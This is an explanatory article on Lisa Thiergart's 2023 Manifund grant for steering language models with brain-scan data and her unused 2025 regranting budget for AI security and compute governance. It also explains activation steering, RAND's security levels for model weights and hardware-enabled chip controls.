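# Lisa Thiergart and Manifund's AI safety regranting: the 2023 grant and the 2025 budget

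## How Manifund regranting works and when Thiergart took part

Manifund is a US charity that funds projects, most of them in AI safety, by giving budgets of donors' money to individual experts, called regrantors, who pick the recipients. A grant made from such a budget is called a regrant. In 2023 two regrantors gave Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist who works on the governance and security of AI, about $30,000 for a project on steering language models with brain recordings. In 2025 Manifund made her a regrantor. Manifund's public index for the 2025 cycle, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 regrants between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them made by her.

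### From donor to recipient

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, pioneered regranting in 2022 and gave out about $100 million in six months. Manifund launched its own version in mid-2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor contributed $1.5 million and nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund's staff chose the others.

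A donor gives money to the registered nonprofit behind Manifund and either divides it among regrantors or lets Manifund divide it. Regrantors then look for established charities, new projects or individuals to fund, and write up their reasons for each grant. Usually the regrantor and the recipient talk first, but anyone can also post a proposal on the site for a regrantor or an ordinary donor to fund. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the nonprofit's mission. If they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. At launch, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

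Manifund's staff can also veto grants. In what looks like the older version of its rules page, Manifund reserved the right to refuse a grant for any reason but promised to "strongly defer" to the regrantor. In a fuller and apparently later version, Manifund expects only "to often defer", and regrantors "recommend" grants rather than deciding on them independently. According to Manifund's review of 2023, several regrantors rushed to use up their budgets at the end of that year and together offered more money than was available, so the staff turned down two recommendations that they would otherwise have approved.

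Manifund publishes every regrant, including the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's write-up. It says this lets outsiders comment and lets regrantors build a track record. It advises people with grants unsuited to publication to use other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the comments under Manifund's launch post, Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, wrote that there was perhaps a 30% chance it would change this policy within a year. One commenter there pointed out that publication exposes some applicants more than others, since people with rare names are far easier to find with a search engine than people with common ones. The rule is still in the later version of the page.

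The index should therefore include grants made from a Manifund budget, but it would not show a sensitive project that a regrantor sent to another funder. This could well happen in security research, though there is no evidence that Thiergart redirected any project this way.

The rules on self-dealing seem to have tightened. Under the rules on the older page, regrantors could fund their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. Under those on the later page, they can do so only "in certain circumstances", projects they advise or are otherwise involved with must meet a more rigorous bar, and they generally cannot pay their own salaries. This matters for the 2025 cohort because several members ran organisations of the kind that apply for such grants.

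### The case for one person's judgement

Most large funders in AI safety wait for applications and decide as a group. At the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, members score each proposal, and the fund supports those whose average score is above a threshold. A regrantor can make a grant alone and is directly responsible for its quality. Manifund argued in its 2025 announcement that this encourages more speculative grants and avoids the problems of review by committee. A regrantor can also approach someone who has not thought of applying. In urgent cases, Manifund says it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. The typical grant it envisions is $5,000 to $50,000 for a project at its very beginning, which is too small to be worth a big foundation's time.

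A commenter on the launch post who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed that solo judgement is better. He said he did his best grantmaking in a team and rather liked averaging votes. Chen replied that coordinating a team takes time and effort, and that for grants below about $20,000 he would lean towards moving faster. That seems right for a travel grant, but the argument is weaker for the six-figure regrants that Manifund has also paid out.

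By 2026 Manifund had past results to cite, and its favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus got its first funding, about $143,000, from four Manifund regrantors in 2023. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculated that if the early money had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting altogether. This is a fundraising argument, based on an example Manifund chose after the fact. The calculation measures how much money later funders were willing to commit, which is only loosely related to any improvement in safety. The example does show that a regrantor can spot a team before the large foundations do.

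The same post has a simpler argument, that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." An expert who makes only a few grants can limit them to opportunities she knows unusually well, while a professional has to keep making grants after the obvious opportunities have run out.

In practice, the speed was uneven. A few weeks into the 2023 round, Manifund's staff wrote in *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* that they were unhappy with their response times to applicants. They had also noticed some "funding chicken" when several regrantors might fund the same project, presumably because each hoped another would go first.

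### Who gets a budget

Manifund considers choosing regrantors its most important decision. The first of its 2025 criteria is good taste in projects and people, meaning a record of being early and right, which start-up investors also need. The second is capacity. Regrantors should ideally spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants, and it helps if their day job already brings them leads. Manifund also wants to cover more places, subjects and types of organisation. It mostly avoids people who already make grants or can influence wealthy donors, since they could probably get a good project funded anyway. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a philanthropic adviser that rarely considers grants below $200,000, because a Manifund budget would let him make small and risky ones.

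The first round had already shown that people with good taste in grants may lack the capacity to make them. According to Manifund, the five regrantors with budgets of up to $400,000 were very well credentialed and very busy, and that sum was not enough to make them set aside much time. Apart from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who made nine grants, they gave less often than the regrantors with $50,000. Until the last weeks of the year, a large part of their money looked likely to go unspent. Some regrantors with smaller budgets were inactive or withdrew, which Manifund said it had expected and planned for. Since the programme has had inactive regrantors before, it would be a mistake to infer a particular reason just because a regrantor makes no grants.

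Manifund has since softened the requirement a little. Its 2026 list of people it hoped to recruit, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, repeats the figure of five hours a month but adds that even quite busy people can do well if good opportunities come to them through their work. Thiergart is not on the list, but little can be concluded from her absence. The section on former regrantors covers people whose past grants "looked good", which excludes anyone without a grant in the index, and Manifund says there that it would gladly have almost any former regrantor back.

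### The objection about networks

The most serious doubt about the programme is still one that a commenter named Gideon raised when it began. He argued that the selling point of regranting is exploration, because many people searching in many places should find projects that a central committee would miss. But if the regrantors all know the same people, they will search the same places. His impression was that the first cohort had nobody from Africa, Latin America or much of Asia. Another participant said that regrantors are much more likely to fund projects they understand and people they know, directly or through their networks.

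One regrantor replied that he did live in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He meant this as a defence, but it rather supports the worry, because it suggests that funding depends on whom a regrantor knows and reads, wherever he lives. Manifund's staff conceded most of the point. They called the first cohort "extremely US/Bay Area-centric", said this was because they were based in San Francisco themselves, and asked for applications and introductions from elsewhere.

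The grants that Manifund singled out for praise at the end of 2023 fit the objection well. Hubinger had mentored the recipient of the Timaeus grant, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, gave a man he had mentored $10,500 for introductory materials on a mathematical theory of learning. Manifund presented both ties as a strength, since a former mentor knows far more about a candidate than a committee can learn from a form. By 2025 it was telling regrantors that good grants are often "local", meaning that they come from the regrantor's own network and are unknown to the big funders. On this view, the model relies on personal ties, and the remedy for narrowness is to choose regrantors with different networks.

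Some evidence suggests that networks matter less than either side assumed. Joel Becker, one of the most active regrantors of 2023, had expected his wide circle of talented acquaintances to give him an edge. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that it turned out to be "largely unimportant." Only one of his grants came from asking his network for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge that he would have had anyway. Chen spent half of his budget on projects that came in through the open call. These are only two people, though, and Manifund also observed in its review that regrantors generally prefer projects they initiated themselves.

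It is doubtful that the remedy has worked. The 2026 list has a heading for people with interesting networks, where Manifund admits that it "could use more of this". The only person listed there is a student working at Constellation, an AI safety centre that had already supplied regrantors for the 2025 cycle. Manifund cites Thiergart, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as grantees who became regrantors, and takes this as a sign that regranting helps it discover people. But these appointments also show Manifund recruiting people it had already funded. Thiergart did bring a speciality, the security of AI systems, that hardly anyone else in the first ten covered.

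### Thiergart's work between the two roles

Thiergart studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich and machine learning at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2023 she joined MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors. There she worked with Alex Turner on activation steering, which changes a language model's output by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. According to Foresight Institute's 2023 profile *Lisa Thiergart*, she was also exploring links between neurotechnology and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The project that Manifund's regrantors funded combined activation steering with neurotechnology.

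In summer 2023 she became research manager at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and in February 2024 she founded its technical governance team (dates from MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart*). The team worked on proposals for regulating AI, the limits of model evaluations, and ways for countries to verify that others are keeping to an agreement about AI. She also advised on the Foresight Institute's AI safety grants.

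By the time Manifund announced its 2025 regrantors, Thiergart had moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, where she led the SL5 Task Force with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. The task force is named after the top level of a five-level security scale that RAND Corporation researchers drew up for AI developers after mapping 38 ways of attacking them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe this level, Security Level 5, as protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that, and the group brought together about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government to work out what was missing. It aimed to let American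 AI companies reach the level within months of deciding to. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, by November 2026 she was chief executive of Security Level 5, a company she had founded to continue the work, and the company was building mock data centres to the new standard.

Manifund's earlier lists confirm that Thiergart was not a regrantor before 2025. Its review of 2023 counts five large regrantors and eleven small ones. An old build of Manifund's people page, which puts regrantors first, starts with sixteen names, the same total, followed by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and then ordinary users. Thiergart is not among the regrantors. The page lists Leopold Aschenbrenner as an investor at Situational Awareness, the fund he started in 2024, so it is recent enough to cover the programme's second year too.

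Manifund's regrantor page listed Thiergart in November 2026, still with her old title at the task force. This doesn't prove that she had an active budget then, because the page keeps listing people long after they stop regranting. Gleave is also listed, for example, but he asks applicants in his entry not to write to him.

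## The 2023 grant to Thiergart for steering language models with brain data

In summer 2023 Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, sought money to record people's brain activity and use the recordings to change what a language model writes. Their Manifund project page is titled "Activation vector steering with BCI". The title is a little misleading, because a BCI, or brain-computer interface, is usually a device that lets someone control a machine with brain signals, and the experiment needed no such device. Volunteers would have lain in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and the researchers would have looked for a link between the scans and the inner workings of a language model.

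### How activation steering works

The project built on activation steering, a technique Thiergart had recently helped develop. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model on which the team first tried the technique, the list has 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds something to them, and after the last layer the model converts them into a prediction of the next token. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues changed the model's output by adding their own numbers to the activations partway through the layers, without retraining the model.

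To make the model more loving, for example, they ran it on two contrasting prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations just before a chosen layer. They then subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector:

v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out, so the vector should mostly represent the difference in sentiment. Next they ran the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, added the vector multiplied by a strength c, and let the model carry on from there:

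new activations = h(prompt) + c × v

Suppose each token had only two activations instead of 1,600. If "Love" gave (3, 1) and "Hate" gave (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0). At a strength of 5, the activations of a token in the user's prompt would change from (−4, 2) to (6, 2). The second number stays the same because "Love" and "Hate" have the same second activation.

The model normally completed the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

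A single example could be a fluke, so the team also measured the effect. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL use wedding-related words in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% normally. The vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other sentences. After the grant, the team added tests on toxic language, which showed more modest results. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112 but made its text somewhat less fluent. It lowered the score of the newer Llama 3 only from 0.114 to 0.108. Some early attempts failed altogether. For example, the team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL switch to French and did not find one.

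### From brain scans to steering vectors

A steering vector can be any list of numbers of the right length, so in principle it could come from a brain scan instead of text, if someone knew how to translate the scan into such a list. Thiergart and Dalrymple cited work showing that a simple linear mapping can translate between the internal representations of different AI models. They hypothesized that simple mappings could also connect some aspects of human brain states to a language model's activations.

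In its simplest form, such a mapping would be a table of weights, W, that converts the measurements from a scan, b, into activations. The researchers would choose the weights so that W × b came close to the model's own activations when a person and the model read the same text. They could then scan someone agreeing with a statement and disagreeing with it, and use the difference for steering:

v = W × (b(agree) − b(disagree))

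This is only an illustration, since the two had not yet decided which features to extract from the scans, how to modify the model or how to measure success. Before settling these questions, they would have had to write a recording protocol, set up a display and keyboard that worked inside the scanner, recruit volunteers, find a scanning centre and get ethical approval.

They hoped for three benefits. The most direct was that a model steered towards the brain states of particular people might better represent those people's attitudes and opinions. The second was to improve reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns what people want. A reward model that had to reproduce humanlike brain states while scoring an answer might be more reliable in situations unlike its training examples. The third was a better scientific understanding of the parallels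 between human behaviour and that of language models. These hopes rested on the idea that AI developers should model how people arrive at value judgements, whereas current methods mostly imitate the judgements themselves.

According to the proposal, AI systems may not make value judgements the way humans do, in which case the work would be "a waste of time". Adrian Regenfuss, who commented on the project page in 2024, found the idea "pretty cool" but worried that activations might be too inflexible to connect human thinking with something potentially very alien. He would have been keener on a plan that also trained language models on brain signals. The reward-model idea involves such training, so his objection applies mainly to direct steering.

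Later research on steering adds to the doubts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues developed a version that averages the difference over many pairs of examples, where Thiergart's team had needed only one pair. This should make the vector depend less on the wording of any single prompt. But in his 2025 master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun found that the averaged version is unreliable for many behaviours. He studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Steering works on average, but its strength varies from one question to the next. Earlier studies he cites found cases where it had no effect or pushed the model the wrong way.

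Braun also found a way to predict when steering will work. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these vectors. Steering tends to be more reliable when the individual vectors point more nearly in the same direction as the average. His explanation is that the model does not represent every behaviour along a single straight line, so adding one fixed vector can only approximate some of them.

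Braun's findings make the first of the hoped-for benefits less likely. A person's opinions are probably harder to reduce to one direction than a topic like weddings, and the brain project would have added a second approximation, from scan to activations. The findings matter less for the reward-model idea, which does not depend on adding a fixed vector. They hardly affect the scientific aim, because learning that no simple mapping exists would also be informative. However, Braun tested one method on one fairly small model and did not work with brain data. His check would have suited the project well, since the researchers could have seen whether repeated scans of the same contrast pointed in a consistent direction before they tried to steer a model.

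Even with better steering methods, a mapping could accurately predict a model's activations from brain scans and still be useless for steering. Brain scans and model activations both reflect a sentence's topic and length, so the mapping might capture only these features and miss what the person thinks about the sentence. Researchers could test this by adding the translated vector and checking whether the model's answers moved towards that person's answers. The plan was for 25 volunteers at an hour each, which is not much data for a mapping that may differ between brains. Pooling the volunteers would give more data but make it harder to capture what is particular to each of them.

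### What the experiment would have cost

Thiergart and Dalrymple asked for about $244,000, made up as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries: a researcher for six months at $10,000 a month and a machine learning engineer for three months at $16,000 a month | $108,000 |
| Tax on the salaries | $50,000 |
| 25 hours in an fMRI scanner at $660 an hour | $16,500 |
| Office space for two people | $15,600 |
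| Computing | $4,800 |
| Laptop for use at the scanner | $3,000 |
| Screens that work inside a scanner, or travel to a centre that has them | $2,000 |
| Part of the researcher's visa costs | $1,776 |
| Contractor to help run the scans | $900 |
| Payments to volunteers | $900 |
| Second-hand keyboard that works inside a scanner | $50 |
| Subtotal | $203,526 |
| 20% buffer | $40,705 |
| Total | $244,231 |

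Salaries and the tax on them come to $158,000, more than three quarters of the subtotal, while the scanner accounts for about 8%.

The project raised $30,150 on Manifund, roughly an eighth of the total. Manifund's record of Thiergart's account shows two donations of $15,000 and one of $150. The money would have paid for the scanner time, the contractor, the volunteers and all the equipment for the recordings, which together cost $23,350. The remaining $6,800 would have paid the researcher for about two weeks and left nothing for the engineer. So Thiergart and Dalrymple could have afforded to collect the data but not to prepare the experiment properly or analyse the results.

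Scanning less would not have saved much either. They described 20 to 25 hours as the minimum and wanted more if possible, and cutting to 20 would have saved only $3,300. A much cheaper version would have needed people who worked for less or whose salaries someone else already paid.

### Why two regrantors paid

The first $15,000 came from Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who ran a cryptocurrency trading fund and had been a professional poker player and a chemistry PhD student. According to Manifund's announcement, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger matched it. The $150 came from Vincent Weisser, whose donations on Manifund are mostly small gifts to AI safety projects.

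Abramovitch interviewed Thiergart before making the grant and published his reasons, most of which are about her. He found her smart and articulate, thought she shared his values, and noted that she could explain clearly why the project was a good idea, which he said applicants often struggle to do. She already did some management and wanted to do more, and he believed AI safety research was short of managers. He also gave weight to Dalrymple's reputation and to Dalrymple having suggested the experiment before seeing the first steering results.

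Abramovitch also relied on other people's opinions. Thiergart had submitted two projects to the Nonlinear Network, through which AI safety researchers sought funding, and its reviewers had given "great feedback" on funding her for them. She was most excited about the brain-data project, and he thought people should nearly always pick the project that excites them most. His only argument about the research itself was that he wanted more tools for tackling alignment and the early results on steering looked promising.

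He admitted that he did not know enough about alignment or neurotechnology to judge whether the experiment was worth doing, and he doubted that many people did. He called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". He also thought the project was expensive. He worried that Thiergart would not work on it full-time, or that it would distract her from her other work, although she had told him that her employer broadly supported her doing both.

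Abramovitch says on his profile that he will fund smart and capable people in his network who share his values, even when he cannot properly assess their research. This differs from the usual case for regranting, in which an expert spots a good project in a field she knows well. But the team had relevant experience. Thiergart had worked for a brain-computer interface start-up and spent eight months in a robotics lab, where she recorded brain signals and ran experiments with human participants. Dalrymple had studied systems neuroscience at Harvard and co-written a paper on the physical limits of recording from large numbers of neurons.

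Hubinger was better placed to judge the alignment side, but he left no comment on the project page, and Manifund's announcement quotes only Abramovitch. For another grant in 2023, Hubinger wrote on Manifund that he was normally somewhat sceptical of fully independent alignment research but trusted the recipient's track record and a personal recommendation. He may have reasoned similarly here, but that is a guess. He was certainly interested in the technique, since he and Alex Turner, Thiergart's former mentor, co-wrote a paper on it with Rimsky and others.

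### What became of the money

Abramovitch meant his $15,000 to get "the ball rolling". He expected a few more funders to contribute enough for at least the cheaper version that the team was discussing with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. On Manifund, only Hubinger and Weisser joined him. According to the proposal, the applicants did not want to spend much time looking for grants because it took so long.

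In early 2024 Abramovitch asked Thiergart for an update. She had not started the project because it had not reached the minimum funding it needed to be viable, an amount Abramovitch did not specify. The money was still in her account. She planned to talk to Dalrymple and decide by the end of March whether to push for more funding, switch to something cheaper or return the money. Abramovitch liked her honesty and remained "bullish" on her. He hoped she would be funded for a large project, whether this one or another.

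Manifund's regrantors did fund more expensive projects in the same few weeks. Abramovitch and Hubinger joined a third regrantor, Tristan Hume, to give $310,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Manifund also raised both men's budgets by $50,000 that month as a reward for the grants they had initiated, but Abramovitch spent none of his increase on Thiergart's project. When he gave $10,000 to the team that became Timaeus, he chose the amount to help it reach a funding threshold of $125,000. His grant to Thiergart, however, left her more than $200,000 short, and from the start it was likely to go unused unless a much larger donor contributed.

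It is unclear what Thiergart and Dalrymple decided. By March 2026 the project page still had no results, new plan or mention of a refund. The public ledger on Abramovitch's profile shows no $15,000 refund by November 2026, but Thiergart could have returned the money to Manifund without it appearing there. An April 2025 copy of her own ledger lists the three donations and no outgoing payment. This is weak evidence that the money was still unspent, because the copy comes from a development version of the site that may have been out of date.

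The worry about Thiergart's time had some basis, since she founded MIRI's technical governance team shortly before the decision was due. Her record there fits Abramovitch's view of her as someone who "can/will just make something happen", though the grant is unlikely to have contributed to it, because she had not yet begun to spend the money.

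## The 2025 budget: what Thiergart offered to fund and what the record shows

On 30 April 2025, Thiergart invited applications for her Manifund budget in a LessWrong forum post, *lisathiergart's Shortform* (2025). She had up to $100,000 to give over the year and wanted to fund "impactful and neglected work" in AI security and technical AI governance. In security, she was especially interested in research on what it takes to reach SL5, prototypes of SL5 components, and hardware security. Her examples in governance were flexHEGs (devices that would enforce rules on AI chips), compute governance and export controls. She asked readers to share the application form with anyone suitable.

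In the call, she gave no reason for her choice beyond "impactful and neglected", but her other work suggests some. The SL5 Task Force had started a month earlier and planned to build prototypes itself, and her former team at MIRI had also worked on hardware security. So she was offering to fund work very close to her own. According to the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile of her, the task force wants to keep unsafe models from hostile states and other malicious groups. It also wants to contain the risk of humans losing control of AI, which would give alignment researchers more time. Thiergart may have had the same aims for her grants.

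### What it takes to reach Security Level 5

The five-level scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers by skill and resources, and proposed a minimum set of defences against each group. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

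| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
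| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the optimists are right, much of the spending on SL5 is unnecessary. If the pessimists are right, it can at best make an attack slower and more expensive. The case for Thiergart's first area is strongest if SL3 is not enough but stronger security could still seriously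 hinder such an operation.

Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because companies would have to start on these now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

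Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft very slow even if every other defence failed. Suppose that a model's weights take up two terabytes and that the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take

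2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why a slow connection protects a large file so well. The same limit would get in the way of ordinary work. Computers that train a model together at several sites exchange huge amounts of data, which staff might have to carry between buildings on encrypted drives. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that need not disrupt much, and others thought they would do severe harm to legitimate work without stopping theft.

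The draft would also require at least two staff members with the highest internal clearance to be present in the secure rooms at all times, and everyone would enter through a double-door vestibule that admits one person at a time. Such measures matter more for research ideas than for weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the approach to technical know-how, some valuable ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which limits on a network connection would not prevent. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

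Chips are another obstacle. The draft calls for AI chips that can hide data from their host computer and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. Manufacturers would need years to close these gaps.

A more basic limitation is that the draft covers models a company uses internally, above all to automate its own AI research. A network without outside connections cannot serve paying customers, so a company that also sold access to the model would need another copy on a less secure system, which a thief could target instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most valuable models to come increasingly from internal research. RAND had wanted more research on securing models that are open to customers, and recommended developing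 a machine learning equivalent of a hardware security module, a device that uses secret keys without ever releasing them.

A budget of $100,000 could pay for some of the research needed before building a secure data centre or a new chip, but not for building either. It would cover about six months of one engineer's work at $16,000 a month, the rate in Thiergart's 2023 proposal. Typical regrants were smaller than $100,000.

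The projects that the task force has offered to trainees suggest what might fit. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists several, including research on supply chains, ways to verify hardware and software, simple custom components, and measurements of how productive researchers are on an isolated network. The last seems well suited to a small grant. It would need no special building, since researchers could do similar tasks with and without an internet connection, and the results would bear directly on the dispute about how much work would be lost under SL5.

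A small grant might also fund a software prototype. On current chips, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could guard against this by running only fixed bundles of operations that have been checked for this danger, which they could do without the chip makers' cooperation. An engineer could try this on a small scale with existing hardware.

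### Controlling AI through chips

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. Chips are also easier to count than ideas or software. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved × time.

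For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost three years. A government that knows who owns the chips can therefore estimate who could train a model of a given size.

Export controls also rely on developers' dependence on chips. A government bans the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, or requires a licence for it, to limit the computing power of developers there. Smuggling can undermine these controls, as can renting chips in another country. A regrant could fund a few months of research into how restricted chips reach their buyers, or a test of a method for checking a chip's location.

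A flexHEG would build the control into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would hold an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and could stop it from breaking agreed rules. It could also use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model or the data. Devices could verify one another's identity and so jointly certify a run spread over many chips.

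If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the key, and the device could no longer sign anything. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The scheme depends on this response because the device would be in the hands of the owner it is supposed to restrain. A state that wanted to cheat could study the enclosure in its own laboratories indefinitely. The SL5 draft also calls for tamper protection and for chips that can prove what software they are running, so hardware security matters to both of the areas Thiergart named, and a single good prototype might be useful for both.

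FlexHEGs are still mostly an idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists rules they might enforce, such as caps on total computation or dataset size, but recommends working in parallel on simpler measures such as offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both building the necessary hardware into new chips and adding it to existing ones. One of their designs repurposes the network interface controller, the part through which a chip exchanges data with other machines. A small team is more likely to make progress with an addition like this than with a new chip, which only a manufacturer could produce.

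Petrie and Aarne wrote their study for ARIA, a British government research agency, and finished it in the same month as Thiergart's call. So flexHEGs already had some public funding. A regrantor could still have considered them neglected if engineers with an early idea had nowhere to apply for $20,000.

### What the grant index shows

Thiergart, Tamay Besiroglu and Aidan O'Gara, all among the first ten regrantors, have no grants in the version of Manifund's index stored in July 2026. Grants in the 2025 cycle add up to about $1.98 million, which agrees with Manifund's headline figure of $2.0 million out of a budget of $2.1 million. The totals for each regrantor follow, rounded to the nearest $5,000 except for very small sums.

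| Regrantor | In the first group of ten | Total granted |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Yes | $450,000 |
| Joel Becker | Yes | $350,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | No | $215,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Yes | $170,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Yes | $120,000 |
| Ethan Perez | No | $110,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | Yes | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Yes | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | No | $100,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | No | $95,000 |
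| Austin Chen | No | $90,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Yes | $85,000 |
| Isaak Freeman | No | $100 |
| Nuño Sempere | No | $100 |
| Lisa Thiergart | Yes | None |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Yes | None |
| Aidan O'Gara | Yes | None |

The other regrantors did not fund her areas much either. Forethought, which studies how to handle the transition to superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Judging by their titles, none of the 20 largest projects concerns SL5, secure hardware or compute governance. The closest is a $41,000 grant from Becker for research on AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than on protecting the models themselves. Further down the list, someone received $1,000 for presenting a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance.

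The list fits Thiergart's description of her areas as neglected, at least among Manifund's regrantors, though titles can be uninformative and a general grant to an organisation may support work on several subjects. Keri Warr of Anthropic, whom Thiergart and colleagues thank in the SL5 standard, has a similar interest and describes herself on Manifund's people page as "especially excited to fund any frontier AI Security efforts". It is unclear whether Warr had a budget, and the index has no grant from her.

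### How much the missing grants prove

Since Manifund publishes all its regrants, an empty record is strong evidence that it had paid out nothing on Thiergart's recommendation by the time the index was stored. The index also seems reliable where it can be checked against another record. Manifund's *Lauren Mangla*, the public profile of one regrantor, lists four outgoing donations totaling $100,000, and the index has the same four donations and amounts. This checks only one regrantor, but an index with many gaps would probably have missed at least one of her grants.

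The profile also shows that Manifund counts pending offers separately from completed donations, so the index might omit a grant that Thiergart had offered but Manifund had not yet paid. The index also would not show an application she turned down, an offer the recipient declined or a recommendation that Manifund's staff vetoed. Its latest entries are from June 2026, so it would miss any later grant. No such grant is publicly known. Manifund's people page still lists her but does not show grants.

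The number of people who applied to her is also unknown. Her post had no replies about six months after she wrote it, but applicants used a private form, so the lack of replies is weak evidence of low interest.

The unspent $100,000 or so in Manifund's $2.1 million budget was probably not Thiergart's share. Manifund announced budgets of at least $100,000 for each of the first ten regrantors, and three of them made no recorded grants. If the $2.1 million had included all three budgets and none of that money had been reassigned, at least $300,000 would have been left over. Even allowing for rounding, the difference between the budget and the recorded grants is at most about $170,000. So either the $2.1 million did not include all three budgets in full, or Manifund gave some of the money to other regrantors.

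Nanda gave away about four and a half times the standard starting budget and Becker three and a half times. *Regranting in 2026*, a Manifund fundraising post, describes a plan for a similar programme that includes extra money for regrantors who are making exciting grants. Manifund may have done the same in 2025, or donors may have added to the regrantors' budgets. Either could explain the large totals without any transfer from Thiergart. She had written of "up to" $100,000, so Manifund may never have set aside the full amount for her.

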